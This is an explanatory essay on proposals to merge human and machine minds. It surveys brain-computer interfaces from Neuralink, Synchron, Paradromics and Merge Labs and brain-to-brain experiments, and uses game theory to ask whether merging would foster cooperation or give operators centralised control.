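# Merging human and machine minds: would it bring cooperation or centralised control?

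## What does it mean to merge human and machine minds, and who proposes it?

Merging human and machine minds, also called integration, means having a machine do part of a person's thinking, with the two so closely linked that they work as one system. Brain implants are the best-known route, but a person who consults a chatbot before every decision may be about as closely integrated. Some proposals go further and would join people to one another through machines, or have a whole population act on one set of goals. Supporters, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, expect integration to keep people and AI from becoming rivals. Critics expect it to give lasting power to whoever runs the connecting system.

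Much of the dispute is about who can alter the machine. The operator is the company, state or person able to change the machine or switch it off. An operator's influence varies widely depending on how the person and the machine connect.

### Five forms of integration

The loosest form of merging needs no surgery, only heavy reliance on an AI assistant. Someone who uses one all day to draft messages, weigh choices and recall facts has handed over part of their thinking, even though the link runs through a screen. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman counted becoming "really close friends with a chatbot" as one way to merge, alongside electrodes in the brain. The operator here is normally the company that hosts the model. It can retrain the assistant overnight, raise the price or withdraw it, and the user can do little except cancel. People who run a model on their own computer avoid most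 of this because nobody else can alter their copy. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* that Altman sees no sense in people running their own models at home.

A brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals between a brain and a computer, makes a tighter connection. A read-only interface records brain activity without changing it. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received Neuralink's first human implant in January 2024. Vance's *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine profile that shares Altman's title, describes how a robot sewed threads carrying electrodes into Arbaugh's motor cortex, the region that directs movement. This let him move a cursor by intending to. Neuralink (2024) reported that he most commonly used the device for six to eight hours a day. His cursor control, measured in bits per second to combine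 speed with accuracy, rose from 4.6 in the first research session, already a record, to 8.0.

Around 870 of the 1,024 electrodes in Arbaugh's implant stopped working, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. He asked whether Neuralink could remove, fix or replace the implant. The company's medical team preferred to avoid another brain operation and gather more information, and Neuralink changed the recording algorithm to make the device more sensitive to the signals it could still pick up. That may well have been the right medical decision, but the company controlled the implant's software and Arbaugh could only ask for changes.

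An implant can also connect a person to an AI assistant, which puts two machines between the person and the result. Euronews' *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Neuralink had connected a human brain to Grok, a chatbot from another company that Musk founded.

Write access differs from read access because the device changes brain activity by stimulating it. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists an upcoming trial of a visual implant for people with severe vision impairment, following a first implant in a blind cat called Kaya. Such an implant must send signals into the brain, so whoever sets the pattern of stimulation, which might be an intruder, partly determines what the wearer sees. The blogger Tim Urban, who interviewed Musk for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future* (2017), warned that a hacker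 could alter a person's thoughts or vote without the person noticing. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), gives a reason to take this seriously: people have long practice at resisting manipulation through speech but none at resisting it neuron by neuron. Read-only access avoids that danger, though an AI system could still use the recordings to learn how people's minds work.

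Minds can also connect to each other. A brain-to-brain link reads a signal from one brain and delivers it to another. In one scene from Urban's essay, which imagines mature versions of this technology, a hiker asks her husband for a connection, he accepts, and he sees, hears and feels what she does. When he has to get back to work, he cuts off every sense except vision, which he shrinks to a small picture at the side of his own view. In another scene, a novice surgeon invites her mentors to watch through her eyes, and when the operation goes badly one of them takes over her hands. The husband controls his connection, but Urban gives the surgeon no clear way to take her hands back. In both scenes, whoever maintains the link could presumably alter or close it for everyone. If several minds were joined closely enough, they might act, and perhaps experience, as one agent, which people call a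 group mind or hivemind. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, expects something like it if people ever upload their minds to computers, because they could swap memories and personality traits, and the boundaries between individuals would become porous.

The last form, which least resembles science fiction, needs no contact between brains. Many people and machines could act on a shared value system, meaning one set of goals or rules, often held in an AI system. If a government adopted one AI adviser with a written list of priorities, and every official and software agent worked from that list, whoever edited it would change what all of them do at once. Editing the list may give someone wider reach than controlling any of the other four forms.

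### From Licklider to Merge Labs

The idea is older than any of these devices. In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who became a pioneer of computing, kept a record of his own working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking for information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He admitted that he had studied only himself, but in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) drew on this record to propose that a computer should take over the clerical tasks and work with a person in real time, as a colleague would. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot survive without each other.

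In Licklider's plan, people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, "at least in the early years". He gave the machine "a clearly secondary status" in such work as diagnosis and recognising patterns. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, therefore seems to overstate the machine's role by reading it as a co-equal partner, in contrast to the engineer Douglas Engelbart's 1962 plan for computers as tools under human control. Licklider did concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, so his symbiosis was an interim that might last 15 years, or 10, or 500. He did not address whether people could stay in charge after that. He also saw that a computer cost too much for one person, and from the start he pictured the machines in other people's buildings, in "thinking centers" that many users would reach over leased lines.

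In 2017 Altman argued for a merge because he thought two species would come into conflict if both wanted to be dominant and only one could be. He wanted people and AI to form "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", though being on one team may not prevent conflict. The alternative he saw was for humanity to serve as a "biological bootloader", the small program that starts a larger one, and then fade away. He wrote that the merge had already begun, since phones tell people what to do, feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. He said he found the algorithms very hard to resist. These are odd examples for a hopeful essay, because in all of them control runs one way, from a company's software to the person.

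Torres, a critic of the whole project, asks who would own the computers that hold merged minds and who would get to join, and answers that rich technologists will never let the masses in. These are good questions, but the answer rests mostly on a reading of billionaires' characters, and the companies' published plans suggest they want to sell to as many people as possible. Wide sales would still leave the question of ownership open. Nearly everyone has a phone, for example, but hardly any users can change what the maker installs.

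In Musk's version, as Wait But Why reported it, a brain interface connected to a personal AI would add a "tertiary layer" to the mind. The two existing layers are the limbic system, which drives appetite and emotion, and the cortex, which reasons. People experience these two as one self, and the AI would feel just as much a part of it, so when the AI solved a problem, the person would think "I got it". Musk argues that people who stay separate from AI risk ending up, at best, like house cats. Thumbs on a phone send information so slowly that an AI would act without waiting for them. A faster connection would integrate the AI more closely with people, making it less "other" and so less likely to turn on them.

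Another of Musk's reasons concerned the balance of power between people. One Superman with a tyrant's character would be a catastrophe, he reasoned, but if everybody were Superman, the many could check the few. He therefore wanted billions of human-AI pairs to make decisions collectively, and Urban thought it an advantage that their goals would vary. Musk looked for safety in having too many goals for any one to win, whereas Altman looked for it in the common purpose of a single team.

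Neither man explained the mechanism in much detail. niplav looked for a clear account of merging, found none, and concluded that most versions would just make interaction faster, since a person at a keyboard can already do almost everything that a person with an implant could do, only more slowly. The comparison with the limbic system is also weak, because the limbic system is not an agent with its own aims and more intelligence than the cortex, whereas a powerful AI might be. Musk expected healthy people to be able to use such devices in eight to ten years, but MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* said flatly that this would not happen. Nine years later, Neuralink's listed trials are still for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or vision loss.

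Talk of merging has since become more commercial and less apocalyptic. In January 2026 OpenAI announced an investment in Merge Labs, a start-up working on less invasive brain interfaces, which Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) argues that technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want, and that brain interfaces will let "anyone" interact seamlessly with AI. It does not mention rival species. The announcement also describes future AI software that can "interpret intent" from noisy brain signals, which would place a company's model between what a person wants and what the computer does. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, another co-founder, Alex Blania, told the journalist Ashlee Vance that such a device is "equally important as AGI itself" (artificial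 general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) because it would make the technology meaningful to people.

Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, makes the case for merging from the user's side. She left for Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain recordings into text, hoping that AI will become a joyful extension of a person instead of a coworker one desperately tries to keep up with. She imagines a morning in 2027 when she briefly thinks about tomorrow's lunch with a job candidate while making coffee, and her AI detects the thought and starts updating a chart for the meeting. She presents this as effortless, and it may be, but the AI is also acting on a thought that she never gave it as an instruction.

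In *Humanity's Next Leap*, published in Hyperdimensional in early 2024, the AI policy writer Dean Ball argues for merging people with machines so that people can keep up with AI. He compares AI to writing, which he calls a "thought technology" because long chains of reasoning were nearly impossible before people could look at their thoughts on a page. He expects everyone to have first a capable AI assistant, then the equivalent of a ten-person company, then a thousand-person one. Nobody could follow all that with an unaided brain, so he wants people and machines to merge faster, probably through wearable devices rather than surgery. An AI with access to brain data might state a person's wishes better than the person can, and might learn know-how that people never write down.

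Ball is wary of early regulation and trusts individuals to choose for themselves, but he worries most about whether they will be able to refuse. He writes that markets are evolutionary processes and that people who merge will probably outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". Despite his scepticism of the state, he concludes that government will eventually have to protect people who opt out. Investors seem to have noticed the same pressure. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes a Silicon Valley that expects people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

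### Telling cooperation from control

Cooperation means that people, or people and machines, act together on terms that each can accept and help shape. Centralised control means that a few actors can steer what many others think or do, and those others cannot steer them in return. Lock-in is a state of power, values or belief that has become nearly impossible to reverse. Either control or lock-in can occur without the other, since a dictator may lose power within a year, and a population may be stuck with values that no living person chose or can change.

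From outside, cooperation and control can look the same, because obedience also produces harmony. For example, there could be two hospitals where every doctor follows the same AI system and nobody argues over treatment. In one, doctors may overrule the system, a department may stop using it, and staff and patients elect the committee that sets its priorities. In the other, the supplier sets the priorities, and a doctor who ignores the system's advice loses access to patient records. A visitor could not tell the two hospitals apart until somebody disagreed.

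The useful test is whether members of the arrangement could, if they wanted to, refuse a particular instruction without punishment, leave without losing something they cannot do without, and change the goals, the rules or the machine while staying in. A right to leave is worth little to someone whose job or eyesight depends on the system. If members can refuse instructions but have no say over the rules, they can only block instructions one at a time while somebody else writes new ones.

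How free a person is to leave is a matter of degree. Arbaugh could stop using his cursor any day, but removing the implant would take a surgeon, and only Neuralink could change its software. He depended heavily on one company, but it hardly dominated him, since a cursor decoder gives its maker little power over what he thinks. Ball's worry shows that competition can also make it ruinous to stay out, even when no operator is to blame. Freedom to leave is a less reliable test when a device can write to the brain. If the operator can adjust what a person wants, that person may be free to leave but never want to, so it also matters whether the operator could have influenced that desire.

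## How close are today's devices to joining minds?

Brain implants now let some paralysed people move a cursor about as quickly as other people do with a mouse, and let a few people who had lost their speech talk at a little over a third of normal speed. But Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, thought joining two minds would probably need at least millions of connections between the brains. Neuralink's implant has only 1,024 electrodes, and in current users they only record brain activity.

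### From neurons to a cursor or a voice

A neuron fires by producing an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. A nearby electrode picks up the pulse as a small change in voltage, and the system counts the pulses in each short interval. In the motor cortex, a neuron tends to fire more when the person intends to move in one direction than in others. Any single neuron is unreliable, so the software combines signals from many.

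The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. If *r*₁ is the firing rate of one neuron, *r*₂ the rate of another and so on, the software sets the cursor's sideways speed to *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ, and uses a separate set of weights for up and down. A neuron that prefers rightward movement gets a positive weight and one that prefers leftward movement a negative weight. The person first watches a cursor travel to targets and tries to move along with it, while the software calculates the weights that best predict the cursor's path. The person then controls the cursor and corrects its path while watching it. Many newer systems use a neural network instead of a weighted sum, but the steps are much the same. Electrodes shift and signals from some neurons disappear, so the software needs regular recalibration.

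Vance describes how Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient, used to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth. Later users have controlled more than screens. According to 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026), Neuralink released a video in July 2026 of a participant driving an electric wheelchair and adjusting its seat by thought alone.

Speech takes more steps because the software has to recover words. Pat Bennett lost her speech to ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Freethink's *Paralyzed woman able to speak again, thanks to brain-avatar interface* explains that she spent about 100 hours trying to repeat sentences while a program learned the brain activity that went with each of 39 basic English sounds. When she then tried to speak, the program estimated the sounds and passed them to a language model, which predicted the most likely words. Stanford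 Medicine (2023) reported a speed of 62 words per minute, more than three times the previous record.

Casey Harrell, who also has ALS, uses a similar system outside the laboratory. It chooses from 125,000 words and speaks them in a copy of his old voice. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that his caregivers learned to set it up without researchers, and that he used it for more than 3,800 hours in almost 23 months. The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* gives his average speed as 56 words per minute, but the accuracy figure in its title comes from controlled tests. At home he rated 79 per cent of more than 180,000 sentences as correct or mostly correct. His sentences averaged about 11 words, so 99 per cent accuracy per word would have made about nine in ten of them perfect. The system evidently did worse in daily life than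 in the tests, though still well enough for him to work full time.

People can also type with an implant. Mass General Brigham describes a system in which the user looks at a keyboard where each letter stands for moving a finger up, down or into a curl, and types a letter by attempting its movement. One man with a spinal cord injury reached 22 words per minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. Calibrating the system took as few as 30 sentences.

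In both the speech and typing systems, a language model corrects the result, so part of the output is predicted. This probably helps with ordinary sentences but hurts with unusual ones. Synchron, a company whose implant picks up a weaker signal, relies more on prediction. 虎嗅网's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) describes a chat feature, built on OpenAI's models, that drafts several replies for the user to choose from. This saves a great deal of effort for someone who would otherwise spell out every letter, but the user's brain contributes only the choice between drafts.

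### Sending a signal back

A device usually writes to the brain by passing a small current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. Stimulating the visual cortex can produce a flash of light, and stimulating the area that handles touch can produce a feeling in the hand. These sensations are crude because the current activates whatever neurons are within reach, including many that a natural sight or touch would not activate.

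Crude signals can still be very useful if the brain learns to interpret them. Sotala and Valpola point out that cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve, generally have only 16 to 22 electrodes, yet many recipients can follow everyday speech without reading lips. Science Corporation's PRIMA implant does something similar for sight. It sits under the retina, where its 378 light-sensitive pixels turn infrared images from camera glasses into current. Holz and colleagues, writing in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2025, gave it to 38 people who had lost their central vision. Of the 32 they could assess a year later, 26 saw meaningfully better. Both devices send signals along a sense organ's normal route into the brain, which is much easier than putting a thought into the cortex.

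A few devices can both read brain activity and stimulate the brain. In *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, Alexander reports that a patient with an implant from the German company CorTec controlled a computer through the same electrodes that stimulated the brain to help recovery from a stroke. CorTec's chief executive called it the first documented case of one implant doing both. The stimulation was a treatment and carried no message, but a link between minds would need similar hardware.

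### How fast the devices are, and how many people have them

Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second. The user picks highlighted squares on a grid. Correct picks raise the score, by more when the grid has more squares, and wrong picks lower it. On a grid of 900 squares, a correct pick is worth about 9.8 bits (the logarithm of 900 to base 2), so someone who makes one correct pick every second scores about 9.8 bits per second.

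In 2017 the best of three volunteers in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Arbaugh later raised his record to 9.51. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) puts an ordinary mouse user at 8 to 10 and reports Neuralink's statement that several participants have exceeded that range. But of the six people whose personal records were listed in ElonX's fan-run *Neuralink statistics* as of January 2026, two were just above 10, with a best of 10.39, and three were between about 5 and 7.

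Arbaugh set his record of 9.51 bits per second with only 15 per cent of his electrodes working, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* If roughly 150 electrodes are enough to match the speed of a computer mouse, a shortage of electrodes probably isn't what limits cursor speed. People can pick targets only so fast, whether they use a hand or an implant. Musk predicted in 2024 that Neuralink would beat the old record by orders of magnitude, but that may be hard while users have to choose every target deliberately.

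Paradromics, an American company that makes a rival implant called Connexus, claims a much higher rate of more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, or more than 100 with a delay of 11. It took those measurements before anyone had a long-term Connexus implant, so they indicate what the hardware can carry, and nobody has communicated at that rate. Paradromics also says its result is 100 to 200 times Synchron's reported performance, which would put Synchron's users at one or two bits per second.

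Ordinary speech is still much faster than communication through implants. Coupé and colleagues (2019), in *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency*, compared 17 languages and found that speakers of each convey about 39 bits per second. Neuralink's best cursor score is about a quarter of that. English speakers talk at around 150 words per minute, so Harrell's 56 words per minute would be roughly 15 bits per second, and the fastest system that Scientific American mentions, at 78 words per minute, would reach about 20. These measures are not strictly comparable, since picking squares differs from talking. Even so, two healthy people would do better to share an idea by talking than by using any of these implants.

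Few people have received these devices. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink had more than 30 participants in November 2026, when American regulators let it start a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. Neuralink had once given investors a plan, reproduced by ElonX, that called for 117 by the end of 2026.

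Synchron had implanted ten people with its first-generation device by 2025, one of whom has used it for more than five years. Surgeons thread it through the jugular vein into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, without opening the skull. This surgery is gentler, but the signal is weaker because the electrodes record through the vessel wall. In the six-person American trial, the median time to place the device was 20 minutes, and it caused no deaths or permanent increases in disability in the first year, MedTech Dive reports. On 12 November 2026 Synchron stopped enrolling people for its second-generation device because of a fault in the lead that connects the electrodes to the implanted electronics. The company says it has found no safety problem and that regulators did not ask for the pause.

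Paradromics (2026) reports that it gave its Connexus implant to its first long-term participant in June 2026, a woman in her sixties with a disease that has badly damaged her speech. By September she was using it to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone. The company also found distinct patterns of brain activity for speech she attempted and speech she only imagined. Detecting imagined speech could matter more for joining minds than a faster cursor would, because imagined speech is closer to thinking. However, an implant that detects it might also pick up words the person did not mean to say.

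China also has several programmes. In March 2025 a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huashan Hospital in Shanghai gave a man who had lost all four limbs a coin-sized implant with very flexible electrodes. After some weeks of training, he could use it to play chess and racing games. The same month, the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing and its partner NeuCyber reported that three people had received Beinao-1, an implant that rests on the surface of the brain without piercing it.

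Studies with groups this small could easily miss rare complications. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, notes that some studies include the same people and that long-term follow-up is incomplete, and declines to call any type of implant generally safe. The risk is reasonable for someone who cannot speak, but hard to justify for a healthy person who wants to think faster.

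### Merge Labs' alternative to electrodes

Merge Labs, the start-up that Altman co-founded, wants to avoid putting anything into brain tissue. It says it plans to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes" and to send and receive information with ultrasound. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) gives its first funding round as $252 million, based on Bloomberg's figures, and lists Bain Capital and the games entrepreneur Gabe Newell among the reported investors. The round is nearly three-quarters of what Synchron has raised in total.

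Ultrasound imaging detects brain activity through changes in blood flow. When neurons fire, more blood flows to them. Sound waves scatter off the red blood cells, and a computer uses the echoes to work out where flow has changed. The method is attractive because it could cover far more of the brain than electrodes do. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), by Aleph, another company in the field, estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, whereas ultrasound could in principle record a million separate points throughout it.

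Functional ultrasound measures blood flow, however, which responds slowly to neural activity. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) gives a resolution of about a tenth of a millimetre but a lag of one to two seconds behind the neurons. A person in conversation says three to five words in that time. Better imaging cannot remove the lag, because the delay is in the blood flow itself.

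The skull is another obstacle, since it blocks and distorts sound. Mineault (2026), in *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch*, says researchers have used ultrasound to image human brain activity during surgery, and in a patient whose skull repair included a piece that lets ultrasound through. Aleph has since produced a detailed image through an intact skull, but it shows blood vessels and does not decode thoughts.

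Merge Labs' molecules may be meant to avoid the delay in measuring neural activity through blood flow. Mineault mentions that gene therapies could one day let ultrasound measure neural activity directly. Mikhail Shapiro, whom OpenAI lists among the co-founders, is known for engineering gas-filled proteins that show up on ultrasound, so the company may intend to have neurons make something similar. If so, the device would avoid brain surgery but might require a permanent genetic change to the user's brain cells, which some people would find more invasive than a wire. Focused ultrasound can also stimulate neurons, so the same equipment could send signals to the brain as well as read them, though Zhang describes systems that do both as still at the proof-of-concept stage. Investors have taken the idea seriously enough to fund it, but Merge Labs has yet to publish a communication speed to compare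 with Neuralink's.

### Experiments that linked one brain to another

Researchers have joined human brains directly, though the messages carried very little information. The best-known human experiment is BrainNet, which Jiang and colleagues described in a 2019 paper of that name. Three people played a game like Tetris. Two "senders" could see the whole screen, but the "receiver", who had to decide whether to rotate the falling block, could not see the gap it had to fit. Each sender signalled whether to rotate the block by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates. Activity in the visual cortex follows the flicker, so electrodes on the scalp could detect which light the sender was watching. A computer then passed the answer on as a magnetic pulse to the receiver's visual cortex. The receiver took a flash of light to mean "rotate" and no flash to mean "leave it".

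The receiver weighed the two answers and replied by the same flicker method. The senders then saw the result and had one chance to send a correction. Five groups of three people took part and got the block right 81.25 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When the researchers corrupted one sender's answers, receivers learned to rely on the other sender. This was a real achievement, but each message was a single bit, which is less than a spoken "yes" conveys, and the receiver had to interpret it like any other signal light.

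In 2015, Ramakrishnan and colleagues in Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory at Duke University recorded brain activity from two or three monkeys at once and had a computer combine the signals to move a virtual arm (*Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*). In one version, each of three monkeys controlled two of the arm's three dimensions, so they had to coordinate. They learned to do this by watching the arm on a screen and earning rewards, but nothing passed from one brain into another.

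The rats had a closer connection. In *Building an Organic Computing Device with Multiple Interconnected Brains*, Pais-Vieira and colleagues recorded from and stimulated the brains of up to four rats, and rewarded the rats for synchronising their brain activity. The linked rats could sort simple patterns of stimulation and store a pattern by passing it along, and they did as well as single rats or better. But the researchers decided what each pattern meant. In a "weather forecasting" task, they encoded changes in temperature and air pressure as stimulation and read the rats' responses as a chance of rain. The rats presumably didn't know what they were computing.

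Other teams have connected people to rats. In *Non-Invasive Brain-to-Brain Interface* (2013), Yoo and colleagues had six volunteers look at a flickering pattern, which triggered a pulse of ultrasound to an anaesthetised rat's brain and made its tail move. The link detected the volunteers' intention with 94 per cent accuracy and took about a second and a half. In *Human Mind Control of Rat Cyborg's Continuous Locomotion* (2019), Shaomin Zhang and colleagues had a person steer a rat through a maze by imagining moving the left or right arm, which a computer turned into stimulation that cued the rat to turn. The rat could not use the link to refuse or to steer the person back.

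These experiments have had few obvious successors in people. Since 2019, most of the money and effort seems to have gone into implants that connect one person to a computer. These implants send information from the brain far better than BrainNet's scalp electrodes did, and Harrell's system could transmit whole sentences to anyone. Methods for getting information into the brain have improved much less, so the practical way to get Harrell's words into another person's brain today would be for that person to hear them.

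### The exocortex

Sotala and Valpola's proposal would need much more than faster messaging. They start from the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. They argue that cutting it surgically splits one mind into two, each with its own knowledge and attention. Joining two brains with enough connections might therefore merge two minds into one.

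They think wiring two brains together directly would probably leave only one focus of attention, making two people a single thinker, so they prefer to give each person an exocortex. This is an artificial extension of the cortex that works as closely with the rest of the brain as the brain's own parts work with each other. The person would first get used to the extension, and some of their memory and thinking would gradually move into it before it was connected to other people's. Each person could then keep a separate stream of attention while drawing on shared memories, so the economist in their example could use a physicist's knowledge without first having to ask the right question.

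Sotala and Valpola think that most of the cortex runs variations of one learning method, and cite experiments in which the hearing area of young animals developed visual responses after surgeons rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes to it. An exocortex running the same method could therefore take on almost any task. They also adopt a theory of attention called biased competition, in which each area of the cortex has several possible interpretations of what is going on, neighbouring areas support some of them, and the best-supported one wins. An exocortex with enough links could also support some interpretations, so it would help determine what the person attends to, as would anyone who could reprogram it.

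Even if all this is right, no current device comes close to joining minds. By their estimate, an exocortex would need at least millions of connections, able to write as well as read. In 2006 researchers used a 96-electrode array in a person, and Neuralink's implant, first used in 2024, has 1,024. At that pace, roughly a tenfold increase in 18 years, reaching a million would take about another 50 years. The pace may well change, particularly if AI speeds up the engineering, so this is more a measure of the gap than a forecast. The device would also have to learn as the cortex does and remain stable for decades, whereas only 39 per cent of the electrodes worked in Neuralink's second recipient.

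More wires might not be enough either. The halves of one brain develop together from before birth, and each adapts to the other's signals. Two adult brains have not done this, and Sotala and Valpola concede that the adult cortex loses much of its ability to reorganise, though they cite evidence that it can adapt if changes come slowly. The split-brain evidence is also less clear than they suggest. In *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could report objects anywhere in their field of view with either hand, and concluded that each was still one conscious person. This gives reason to doubt that connecting two brains with 200 million fibres, the number cut in split-brain surgery, would reliably merge their minds.

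### Which forms exist now

Only one of the five forms, heavy reliance on an AI assistant, is already common. Read-only implants work, but only dozens of people with severe disabilities have used them, mostly in trials. Devices that write to the nervous system are older and more widely used, if cochlear implants count, but they deliver sound, sight or treatment and cannot insert a belief. Links between brains have carried single bits in laboratories, and nobody has made a group mind.

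A shared value system already partly exists because AI companies train their assistants on written principles and supply the same model to millions of people. Users do not have to adopt those principles, but they get advice from a system trained on them. Neither this form of merging nor reliance on an assistant requires advances in neuroscience, so any early effect of merging on cooperation or control will probably come through ordinary screens.

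## Why would joined minds cooperate?

People whose minds are joined might cooperate because they come to care about each other's interests, because they can see each other's intentions, or because they stop thinking of themselves as separate. Each of these can produce cooperation in a simple game, but the first two must be mutual. If only one player cares about the other, or only one player's intentions are visible, that player ends up exploited in the same game.

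### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study why two people fail to cooperate even when both would gain. Suppose Ana and Ben fish the same lake and have agreed to limit their catch. Keeping to the limit counts as cooperating, and secretly exceeding it counts as defecting. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, and nobody will punish a cheat.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
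|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 0, Ben 5 |
| **Ana defects** | Ana 5, Ben 0 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

Ana does better by defecting whatever Ben does, because she gets 5 instead of 3 if he keeps to the limit and 1 instead of 0 if he doesn't. The same is true for Ben, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping to the limit. A single round leaves out the reasons real neighbours have to cooperate because they expect to meet again, since those reasons have nothing to do with joined minds.

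### Caring about the other player

Suppose a link makes Ana care about Ben's catch as well as her own. Let *w* be the value she places on one of his points relative to one of hers, so *w* = 0 means she doesn't care about his points and *w* = 1 means she values them as much as her own. If Ben cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to Ana and defecting is worth 5, so she cooperates when *w* is above two-thirds. If Ben defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* to her and defecting is worth 1 + *w*, so she cooperates when *w* is above one-quarter. So when *w* is above two-thirds, cooperating is her best choice whatever he does. If he cares as much about her, he cooperates too, and they get 3 points each.

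When concern is weaker, with both players' *w* between one-quarter and two-thirds, each wants to do the opposite of the other. Ana would cheat if Ben were honest, but if he cheated, she would rather give way than ruin the lake for both of them. Whoever commits to cheating first gets 5, because the other player then prefers to stay honest.

One-sided concern is worse still. If Ben cares nothing for Ana, he defects, and she cooperates anyway once her *w* passes one-quarter. She needs much less concern to tolerate exploitation than to take part in fair cooperation. When she cooperates with a defector, she loses one point and gives him four, whereas with an honest partner she loses two and gives him three. She is content with the result by her own scoring, so if an operator could raise her *w*, she would not complain.

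David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, hopes to raise everyone's concern for others at once. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) starts from mirror-touch synaesthesia, an uncommon condition in which people feel a stab of pain when they see someone else get hurt. If everyone had a more general version of it, Pearce argues, deliberate unfriendliness would become "biologically impossible", because nobody wantonly hurts others while feeling their pain as their own. He expected scanners that read two brains at once to soon offer something similar. In the fishing game, this would amount to giving everyone a *w* of 1.

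Pearce's argument depends on people being unable to turn the feeling off. In Tim Urban's imagined scene, the husband shrank his wife's experience to a small picture when he had to work. Someone about to cheat a partner would have a stronger reason to do the same. People also fight over things other than their own comfort. A missionary who felt all of a heretic's distress might still think conversion was worth it.

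Pearce himself expects that most people today would find mutual mind-reading traumatic and that most relationships would collapse in acrimony, because many thoughts are unkind. He also considers boosting oxytocin, a hormone involved in trust and bonding, but warns that people who had the boost would be open to exploitation by people who had not, as in the game where only one player cares about the other.

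Researchers can already raise concern for others slightly by stimulating the brain. Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, passed a weak alternating current through the scalps of 44 people, aiming to synchronise an area at the front of each person's brain with one further back. The participants' brains were not connected to each other. Participants repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each participant gave to the partner's money, with the weights on self and partner adding up to 1.

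The average weight on the partner rose from 0.13 under sham stimulation, when the current ran only in brief bursts, to 0.15 under real stimulation. The effect was modest (0.37, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium), and generous choices rose only from 15 to 16 per cent. In the fishing game's terms, *w* rose from about 0.15 to about 0.18. Fair cooperation would require a *w* of two-thirds, or 0.40 on the researchers' scale, so someone with the average weight would still defect whatever the partner did. The researchers did not record brain activity during the stimulation, so they could not confirm that it had synchronised anything.

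Still, the device made participants care very slightly more about strangers without their knowing which kind of stimulation they were getting at any moment. This looks like a weak route to world peace, but it does suggest that an operator with write access could influence how much someone cares, and a future device might do so far more strongly.

### Reading the other player's intentions

Ana and Ben could also stay selfish and still cooperate, because each can tell what the other is going to do. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by agreement* in the 1980s that self-interested people have good reason to accept moral limits on their behaviour, since everyone often ends up worse off when each person pursues their own gain directly. He thought a rational person would become a "constrained maximiser", who cooperates only with people expected to do the same. This works only if people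 can judge each other's character. Gauthier assumed people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their character better than by guessing, though not perfectly.

Suppose Ana and Ben each cooperate only with people they read as cooperators, and they read each other correctly. Each gets a payoff of 3. A defector gets 5 from a partner he fools and 1 from a partner who catches him. If partners catch defectors with probability *q*, defecting earns an average of 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 5 − 4*q*, which is less than the 3 from cooperating when *q* exceeds one half.

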